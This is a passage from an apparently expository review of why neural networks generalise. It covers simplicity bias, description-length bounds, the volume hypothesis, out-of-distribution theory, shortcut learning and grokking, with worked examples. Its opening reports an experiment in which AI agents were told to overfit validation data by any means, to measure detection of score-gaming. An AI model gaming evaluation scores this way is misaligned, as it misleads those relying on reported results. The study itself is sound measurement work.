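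To certify the explorer as well, Bertran and colleagues limited its feedback after each attempt to whether the new model beat the previous best. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement, so 24 bits are enough to describe one. On the five classification tasks, a sharper form of the bound put the true accuracy within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the validation accuracy. The explorer did at least as well as it did when it saw full scores.

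They also made agents overfit on purpose, by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 points, but at only six of the other 64. All of this assumes that the language model behind the agents had not already memorised the validation data, since the reproducer would then have information that isn't in the message. Bertran and colleagues see no sign of this in their results, but they can't rule it out without newer datasets.

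## Which functions networks prefer, and whether that explains their success

The description-length bound applies to a network after training, so it doesn't explain why training so often produces networks with short descriptions when the same architectures can also memorise noise. Most settings of the weights may compute simple functions, in which case almost any search would find a simple function. Researchers can check this without training, by drawing weights at random and recording which function the network computes each time.

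### What random weights compute

Each setting of the weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

A very small example is a single unit with two binary inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third constant, and outputs yes if the sum is positive. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs. If the two weights and the third constant are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, 55% of draws produce a unit that gives the same output for every input. Another 4.8% produce "the first input is 1", and 1.5% produce "both inputs are 1". None produce "exactly one input is 1", because no values of the weights and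 constant can compute it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, about 2,000 weights in all. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a string of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38). They drew 100 million random settings of the weights. Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than 1 in 10^22 if all functions were equally likely. The architecture could compute the others too, and when they trained it on 1,000 functions picked uniformly at random, it fitted every one perfectly.

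The frequent functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which reads the string of 128 answers from start to end and counts the new patterns. The probability of a function f stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity K(f):

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b are the same for all functions. Here a was about 0.38 and b about 0, so every ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 14. The formula is modelled on a theorem about random computer programs. Valle Pérez and colleagues say the version for neural networks is not yet fully rigorous, although it also fits many other systems.

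The inequality limits only how common complex functions can be. A simple function can still be rare or impossible. For example, the single unit cannot compute "exactly one input is 1". Other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't establish one meaning of "simple" over the others.

To see whether the preference helps with learning, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data and on average gets half of the other inputs wrong. The network did much better on simple targets, and kept some advantage unless the target was close to the maximum complexity.

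### Varying the strength of the preference

A network differs from a uniform pick in many ways, so something other than its preference for simple functions might explain its success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of that preference. They used the same seven-input task but replaced the ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and drew the weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In a deep tanh network with a large σ, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then tend to produce unrelated outputs, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

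After training to fit 64 inputs perfectly, networks with σ = 8 made far more errors on the other 64 inputs than networks with σ = 1 when the target was simple. The networks with σ = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target, while those with σ = 1 typically learned simpler ones. The difference in errors shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

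The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. At σ = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−K, so random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. At σ = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this is not enough to outweigh the greater number of complex functions. If the probability fell as 2^−0.8K, for example, each 120-bit function would be 2^80 times less likely than each 20-bit function, but there would be 2^100 times as many of them, so as a group they would come up about a million times as often.

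Changing σ also changes where training starts and how easily it proceeds, so the extra errors could come from poorer training. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without any training, using Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) ∝ P(f) × P(S | f).

The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and it depends only on the network. The likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f fits the whole training set S and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the data. The average likelihood over training sets with m random examples is (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of all inputs that f gets wrong. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 64 examples in a random training set about once in 850 tries.

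They grouped functions by complexity and multiplied the prior for each level by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions at that level. The products matched the main trends in the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for three targets and both values of σ. This is good evidence that the prior caused the difference, at least in this small system.

Mingard and colleagues couldn't repeat the calculation for images, but the pattern of errors was similar. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks generalised worse as σ rose. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of a small σ. Mingard and colleagues present the preference as a reason why large networks generalise at all. They expect other causes, including the useful features networks learn during training, to explain why some generalise better than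 others.

### Whether gradient descent adds its own preference

Random weights are a guide to trained networks only if gradient descent reaches functions in roughly the same proportions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probability that SGD ends at a function that fits the training data with the probability that random weights compute that function, given that those weights fit the data. They estimated the first probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks. The two probabilities correlated strongly for several architectures on two-class tasks, including handwritten digits and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser and batch size make only second-order differences. However, they estimated the probability for random weights with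 an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

A related idea is the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions in weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. The most direct test is "guess and check", drawing random weights until some fit the training data. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024. They attributed the result to the initialisation and the scaling of the loss, and found that the guessed networks did worse. But guessing is so slow that they could use only two classes and at most 32 training examples. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026) used a simulation method from physics with much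 larger training sets, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated what proportion of the possible weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm walks randomly through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is and tends to reject moves towards the common ones. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

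The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. "Sampled" is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data perfectly, and "trained" is the average accuracy after gradient descent.

| Training examples | MNIST, sampled | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, sampled | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
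| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap narrowed with more data here and in most of their other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's preference is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This may well reconcile the earlier results, but the trend depends partly on how the gap is measured. On MNIST, the sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, while on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Even 600 examples is only 1% of the MNIST training set, and ordinary networks don't have two-valued weights.

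The advantage of training doesn't seem to come from the randomness in SGD. Gradient descent on the whole training set at once did better than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies the same question mathematically in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which matrices act as layers. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the layers get wider, and then does worse than gradient descent, but generalises better as layers are added. So there may be no general answer, even in simple settings.

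The preference for simple functions therefore seems to be largely built into the architecture, and training adds to it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Andrew Gordon Wilson) both defend simplicity as an explanation for networks' success. They also make a stronger claim, citing Chiang's result as evidence that good generalisation doesn't require gradient descent. Peleg and Hein's results and the table make this claim doubtful for small training sets, but the rest of the papers' argument needs only a preference for simple solutions, whatever its source.

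### Structured data and the no-free-lunch theorems

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right answer is simple. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no preference helps on average over all possible problems. In the seven-input task, for example, there are 2^64 ways to fill in the answers that the learner hasn't seen. For any unseen input, the answer is yes in half of them and no in the other half, so every learner averages 50% on the unseen inputs, whatever it predicts. This is one of several no-free-lunch theorems, which people often cite to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method.

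Goldblum and colleagues reply that the no free lunch theorem averages over the wrong problems. Almost all possible labellings look random, while real labels, such as those of CIFAR-10, can be compressed far more than would be likely by chance. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about its data, but not that images, sentences and spreadsheets need different assumptions.

Goldblum and colleagues tested how widely one preference applies by training convolutional networks on tables of data from areas such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. Neighbouring columns in a table, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, may be unrelated. The networks still did well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance.

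They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple sequences in a cruder test. That test used strings of ten symbols and counted a string as simple if it repeated a short block.

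Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias. Unlike a hard bias, which rules some functions out, it leaves them available in case the data require them. One of his examples is a polynomial with terms up to x^15, trained with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line, but the model can still use the higher powers if the data follow a complicated curve. Across three problems and a range of data sizes, this model did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial with the same powers.

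Mingard and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for neural networks. They capped complexity by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a set limit. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. As the cap rose above the target's complexity, the error of an unbiased learner grew steadily. The error of networks with σ = 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

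### The objection that no theorem supports the new razor

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these explanations leave out a step. The classical theorems are about classes of models. If a class has low capacity, with enough data every model in it probably has a true error close to its training error, whatever the source of the data. This gives a reason to choose a simple class even without assuming that the world is simple.

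In the newer explanations, an individual trained network counts as simple if its weights have a small norm, its function is smooth or it has a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to generalisation in the way that the classical theorems do for classes of models. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about which models are good look like an application of Occam's razor.

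How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, and a learning problem doesn't come with a language. Anyone who says that simple models do well therefore has to defend a more specific claim, that models do well if they have a short description in a particular language or a small norm in a particular parametrisation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a few ways to close the gap but don't endorse any. One is to assume that the world is simple, much as the philosopher Eddy Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find such a general assumption hard to believe. The success of neural networks might be evidence for it, but that would not explain why they succeed.

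Another explanation is that people make data simple when they choose categories, collect examples and sort them. This probably applies to CIFAR-10, whose creators picked ten distinct classes, and it may apply to the tables that Goldblum and colleagues used. It seems less plausible for text from the internet, because language models are trained on it largely as people wrote it.

The last approach is to give up looking for a general principle and look instead for the structure in each domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for instance, argue that real images have particular statistical regularities, including power laws, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat, though it fits the evidence that a weaker preference for simplicity works better on some tasks.

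### Whether the description-length bound closes the gap

Wilson would answer that the missing theorem exists, since the description-length bound gives each network its own limit on the true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply, in a footnote on such bounds, that the limit is useful only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, and that this is again an assumption about the problem.

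The bound is stated for individual models, but it works because few models can have short codes. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) binary strings of up to L bits, so a network with an L-bit description belongs to a small set fixed before seeing the data. The proof doesn't depend on what the networks compute, so it would be just as valid for a code that used ten bits for a table of random answers and a million bits for a straight line.

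For example, suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images. If it has a 1,000-bit description in a code fixed in advance, its true error is at most 1.4%, with 95% confidence. The same network might take 100,000 bits in another code, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. The network makes the same errors on new images whichever code is used, so Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly argue that the short description can't be what makes it accurate.

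Their objection is weaker against the guarantee itself. Once someone has fixed the code, they can measure both the training error and the description length. The conclusion that the 1,000-bit network has an error of at most 1.4% assumes only that new images come from the same source as the training images, not that the world is simple. The classical theorems likewise require someone to choose a class of models in advance, and don't guarantee that the class contains a good one.

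Guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the data, shows how a soft preference for some functions can limit error much as a small class of functions would. Suppose random weights compute the target function with a probability of 2^−20. Pakman and colleagues point out that the search will then take, on average, at most about a million tries to find a network that fits the data. It is therefore roughly like choosing from a class of a million functions, however many the architecture can express. With 1,000 training examples, a class of that size would limit the error to about 1.7%. This argument applies to ordinary training only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like random sampling.

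The assumption comes earlier, in expecting that a network with a short description will fit the data at all. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and networks with descriptions of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of them. No theorem implies that the labels people care about are among these few. Wilson and Goldblum have good evidence that real labels often have short descriptions in the codes that suit neural networks, and the experiments with σ suggest that this match matters. But they don't have a general explanation of why the match exists, so we can't assume the preference will help on a new kind of problem.

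The choice of language matters less when there is a lot of data, as long as the alternatives are ordinary programming languages. If a 2,000-bit program can translate one language into another, switching adds at most 2.8 percentage points to the bound with 50,000 examples and no training errors. With 500 examples, the same 2,000 bits are enough to make the bound useless.

The bound is also of little use in the case that Sterkenburg and colleagues find most puzzling, where a network fits wrong labels perfectly and still does well on new data. Suppose 10% of 50,000 ten-way labels are wrong at random. A network that reproduces them all needs about 39,000 bits just to record which labels are wrong and what they are. With any code fixed in advance, the formula for networks without training errors then gives an upper limit of at least 54% on the error rate, though the actual rate may be much lower.

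Wilson counts such cases as explained, because altering more of the training labels lowers both their probability under the prior and the network's test performance. The theory correctly predicts that performance will fall, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's error will be low.

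## When theory predicts that simple solutions survive a change of conditions

The description-length bound covers only new data from the same source as the training data. A classifier can get every example from that source right and still be wrong about inputs the source never produces. If the source's photographs always show water birds in front of water, a rule that uses only the background makes no mistakes on the training photographs or on any others from the same source.

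Suppose a learner trained on these photographs has to classify a duck on dry land. Its user may want to know the kind of bird or the kind of habitat. The training labels are the same for both purposes, so the learner gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. If all the new photographs are mismatched in this way, the error rates for the two purposes add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows more generally that no learner that sees only the source data can guarantee a low error on both of two targets that share those data.

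Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one source should do well on another. A standard answer is the inequality

error on the new source ≤ error on the training source + discrepancy + shared error.

Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often on one source than on the other. The discrepancy is the largest such difference for any pair. The shared error is the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on the two sources.

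For example, suppose the class contains only two rules, one that looks at the background and one that looks at the bird and is always right. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs and 5% of the new ones, so the rules disagree on 5% of the training photographs and 95% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 90 points, and the shared error is zero. The inequality limits the error on the new photographs to 95% for the background rule, which is its actual error, and to 90% for the bird rule, which makes no errors. The limits are close because the discrepancy depends on the class and the sources, whichever rule the learner picks, and the inequality has no term for the rule's simplicity.

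Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the two sources resemble each other. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines this requirement.

The problem also occurs in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained networks for images, medical scans, text and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did about equally well on held-out data from the training source, but their results differed when they were tested under changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data.

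They distinguish this from cases in which a misleading feature improves the score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged cancerous. Ignoring the ink would probably have lowered its score on held-out images from the same source. In such cases, a preference for simplicity has to outweigh a loss of accuracy, whereas in an underspecified problem it only has to choose between solutions that score equally well.

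### When the data rule out every simpler rule

Choosing the simplest rule that fits the training data works if the data contradict every wrong rule that is as simple as the right one or simpler. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies this for rules that answer yes or no to a string of binary digits. The learner sees the right answer for every string up to a certain length and returns the simplest rule that fits. The paper examines how long the training strings must be for the returned rule to be right on strings of any length.

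One family of rules is the finite automata, machines that read a string one digit at a time and store only which of c states they are in. For these, training strings of up to 2c − 2 digits are enough. For example, a two-state automaton can compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The learner then needs only the seven binary strings of up to two digits, including the empty one. A one-state automaton can't fit them, because it gives every string the same answer. The seven answers determine every step of the two-state automaton, so it will also classify much longer strings correctly, such as one of a million digits.

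Chen and colleagues prove that no other learner can succeed with shorter strings in the worst case. But for richer families, it may be impossible to know what length is enough. Context-free grammars, for instance, can express rules such as "every bracket that opens must close". The simplest grammar that fits is right once the training strings are long enough, but no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If a program could, comparing any two grammars on all strings up to that length would show whether they always agree, and computer scientists have proved that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

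If the training strings are too short, the simplest rule that fits them may be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four digits, it accepts only 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings fits perfectly and may well be shorter than one that compares the counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

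### A theorem about the simplest fit

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, prove a guarantee for a new source directly. They consider a model with weights β and a measure R(β) of its complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights. Many settings of the weights may minimise the expected loss on the training source. Ge and colleagues assume that the true model, the one that also works on the new source, is the simplest of these. They also assume that only the inputs change, and that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. The learner minimises

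training loss + λR(β),

where λ sets the strength of the preference for simplicity.

In the constant-gap case, every other fit is more complex than the true model by at least Δ. With n examples, chance shifts the training loss away from its expected value by at most about B√(log n / n), for some constant B. Ge and colleagues set λ to 8B/Δ times √(log n / n). The penalty on a wrong fit is then larger than the penalty on the true model by at least 8B√(log n / n), which is more than chance can offset. As n grows, λ shrinks, so the penalty distorts the true model's weights less. The excess loss on the new source falls as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Part of the bound on this loss is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that part.

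In the vanishing-gap case, other fits may be almost as simple as the true model, but only if their weights are almost the same. A fit that is more complex than the true model by Δ must have weights within Δ^τ of the true ones, where τ is at least 9. The excess loss then falls as 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), which is about 1/n^0.93 for τ = 9 and approaches 1/n as τ grows.

This condition is too strong for any continuous family of fits to meet. Suppose one input is always zero in the training data, so its weight doesn't affect the fit. If R is the sum of squared weights, the simplest fit sets this weight to 0, and setting it to 0.1 raises R by only 0.01. With τ = 9, the condition would require the change of 0.1 to be at most 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. More generally, a short step along a continuous family of fits changes a smooth R by at most a fixed multiple of the step's length, but the condition would require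 a step of 10⁻⁹ to raise R by at least 0.1. The second theorem as stated therefore adds nothing to the first.

This matters because the fits of a neural network do form continuous families. The weights into a ReLU unit can grow gradually while the weights out of it shrink to compensate. The constant-gap theorem requires the fits to be isolated points, so it doesn't cover such networks either. Ge and colleagues discuss a smaller version of this problem, in which two settings of the weights give the same predictions and are equally complex. They expect to solve it by treating the two settings as one model.

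Even where the theorem applies, it assumes that the simplest model that fits the old data is the one that works under new conditions, which is the point in dispute. If the background always matches the bird in training and the background rule has the smaller R, the penalty will lead the learner to choose the background rule.

### The three-bit experiment

Ge and colleagues base their assumption on an experiment with an image generator. They trained it on pictures of circles with one of two backgrounds, two colours and two sizes, so a three-bit label describes each kind of picture. The training pictures had only the labels 000, 001, 010 and 100, but the generator also produced good pictures for the other four labels.

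They then simplified the task by replacing the pictures with the labels. A small network received three numbers and had to return the same three. Its 400 training examples lay close to the four training labels. On inputs close to the other four labels, its mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.016, compared with 0.0006 in training, so it had more or less learned to copy any input.

For comparison, they trained other networks to copy inputs near the training labels but return something else near the other four labels, such as a different label or the same label with every bit flipped. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights.

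The result fits the assumption, but the comparison is uneven because the deviating networks had to fit another 400 examples with altered outputs. Copying is a linear function, and changing it to fit arbitrary points is likely to take larger weights. The experiment therefore suggests that these deviations require larger weights, but many other functions fit the four training labels, and some might have smaller weights than the copying network.

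### Restricting what the model can see

Another approach is to withhold the information that a shortcut would use. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Chain-of-thought models wrote out their working and had access to all of it at every step. Recursive models started a new text for each subproblem, had access only to that text, and returned the answer.

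Restricting what a model reads makes little difference in distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that reads everything can imitate the recursive model with a constant-factor increase in size, so its description-length bound is at most a constant factor worse. With enough data, both kinds of model were almost always right on new expressions from the same source.

When the working was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. To test whether shortcuts could cause such failures, Yang and colleagues added some to the training data. In one test, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model gave that number as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The recursive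 model, which couldn't see the number, was right 87.3% of the time.

They also prove that a rule shorter than the intended kind must fail somewhere. Suppose a rule that reads all the working fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then it gets at least one subproblem from the training data wrong when given that subproblem alone. Otherwise, it would still fit the data if given only the current subproblem each time, which contradicts the assumption that every fitting rule limited to the current subproblem is longer.

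The restriction works only if the engineers know which information is relevant, and the guarantee covers only subproblems that occurred in training. In Wilson's terms, the restriction is a hard bias. A soft preference for simple rules was enough in distribution, but it didn't protect the chain-of-thought model when conditions changed.

### When simplicity competes with accuracy

Often the rival rules don't fit the training data equally well, and then the amount of data matters. Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network is close to the solution with the shortest two-part description of the training labels. The cost of a solution, apart from a constant that is the same for all of them, is

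L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits that describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions.

This example compares three invented solutions for the bird photographs. A shortcut that uses the background takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label. A robust rule that uses the bird itself takes 250 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label. An environment-specific rule takes 1,250 bits and wastes none, because it identifies where each photograph was taken and uses the peculiarities of that place. The table gives the total number of bits for each solution.

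| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 260 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 350 | 1,250 |
| 3,000 | 950 | 550 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 30,050 | 10,250 | 1,250 |

The robust rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it uses fewer bits in total after 200/0.2 = 1,000 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 1,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.1 bits per label, so it uses fewer bits in total than the robust rule after 10,000 examples. The robust rule therefore has the lowest total only between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

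There may be no such range. With 4,000 examples, the shortcut and the environment-specific rule both have a total code length of 1,250 bits. If the robust rule took more than 850 bits to describe, its total would exceed 1,250 bits, and the learner would switch directly from one unreliable rule to the other. If the shortcut fitted the training data as well as the robust rule, its total would stay shorter for any number of examples.

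### The coloured-digit test

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether the digit was 5 or more, and each image could contain three clues:

- The shape of the digit.
- Its colour. In one environment, red digits were 5 or more and green ones were less than 5. In the other environment, the colours had the opposite meanings.
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own list of patterns, so a network that memorised the lists could tell what the colour meant.

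In scenario A, three-quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no watermarks. Colour alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode. The digit's shape determines the label completely but is harder to learn.

In scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels and chose each digit's colour to match its final label, whether or not it had been flipped. Shape then leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, while colour and watermark together leave none. However, using colour and watermark requires memorising 100 patterns.

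To estimate L for a solution that uses only shape, they shuffled the other clues so that only shape predicted the label. They then trained networks on increasing amounts of this data and calculated the regret of the prequential code. They measured the bits per label on held-out images with all the clues in place. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough version of a rule takes fewer bits to describe than a finished one.

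Separately, Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on the original images. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in scenario A and from shape to watermarks in scenario B, at about the predicted sizes. They then varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermarks. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Longer lists of watermarks delayed the switch to them, as the formula predicts.

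This is good evidence for the formula in a small setting, but the predictions are less independent than they seem, because the regret largely measures how many examples a network needs to learn a clue. It is not very surprising, then, that networks start to use a clue when they have about that many examples. It is more informative that the formula also predicts how the difficulty of learning one clue trades off against the accuracy of another.

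Marty and colleagues also point out that their candidate solutions use entirely separate clues, so the theory predicts sudden switches, whereas real networks shift gradually and can combine clues. In real tasks, many features are partly predictive, they interact, and there may be no dominant one. They used small networks and simple images because the prequential code takes so much computation.

### Why more data can make a network less reliable

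If the formula holds more widely, collecting more data can fix one failure and cause another. In the invented example, a network trained on 500 photographs relies on the background, one trained on 5,000 relies on the bird, and one trained on 50,000 relies on the peculiarities of each place, which may not help anywhere else. An in-distribution test wouldn't reveal the second failure, because each change in what the network relies on improves its predictions on photographs from the same source. Marty and colleagues suggest that a limited training set can therefore act as a regulariser.

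The switching points also depend on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of the robust rule, so that the network adopts it with fewer examples. But pretraining could also shorten the description of the environment-specific rule, in which case the network would also abandon the robust rule sooner.

Collecting data from more places may be better than collecting less data. More varied backgrounds make the shortcut less accurate, and an environment-specific rule must cover more places. Suppose this raises the shortcut's waste from 0.3 to 0.5 bits per label and doubles the length of the environment-specific rule to 2,500 bits, while the robust rule stays the same. The robust rule then needs the fewest total bits from 500 to 22,500 examples, instead of from 1,000 to 10,000.

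## Experiments on small tasks where the correct rule is known

Theorems about changed conditions usually have to assume that the simplest solution that fits the training data is the right one. Researchers can't check this assumption for photographs, because nobody can write down the right solution. In a small artificial task, they choose the rule themselves, so they can test a network on every possible input, or build a perfect network by hand and compare its complexity with that of a trained one.

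Experiments on small tasks nearly always use a short rule, such as addition or counting, so the right answer is simple by construction. They therefore can't show how often the right answer is simple in ordinary data, but they can test whether training finds a short rule when one exists, and which measures of complexity change when it does.

### Grokking in modular addition

In addition modulo 113, the numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such a delayed jump, named it grokking.

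Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first layer converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn changes nothing, so the numbers wrap around automatically.
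3. For each candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99.

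To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they looked for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 steps, deleting the five frequencies did not hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was relying on memorisation. From then until step 9,400, deleting them did increasing harm, although test accuracy hardly moved. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised and its weights shrank sharply. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore came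 at the end of a gradual change.

### Why weight decay favours the general rule

The network already fits the training data when it switches to the new mechanism. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight decay. It describes two parts of the network, called circuits, one of which memorises the training pairs while the other computes the sum. Both raise the right answer's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. A higher logit lowers the loss even when every training answer is already right, but it usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces a given logit with a smaller weight norm.

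If the network learns to memorise sooner but the adding circuit is more efficient, memorisation dominates at first and addition gradually replaces it. Varma and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with two adjustable lookup tables instead of real circuits. Grokking disappeared when they made the general table less efficient or let both tables learn at the same speed.

Memorisation needs more squared norm with each extra training example, while the adding circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples. If memorisation took 0.5 units per example and the adding circuit took 800 units in total, the critical number would be 1,600. The two-part code involves the same trade-off, since a 100-bit rule shortened the message only when there were more than about 140 labels.

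The measured norms fitted this account. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, while networks that had learned to add did not.

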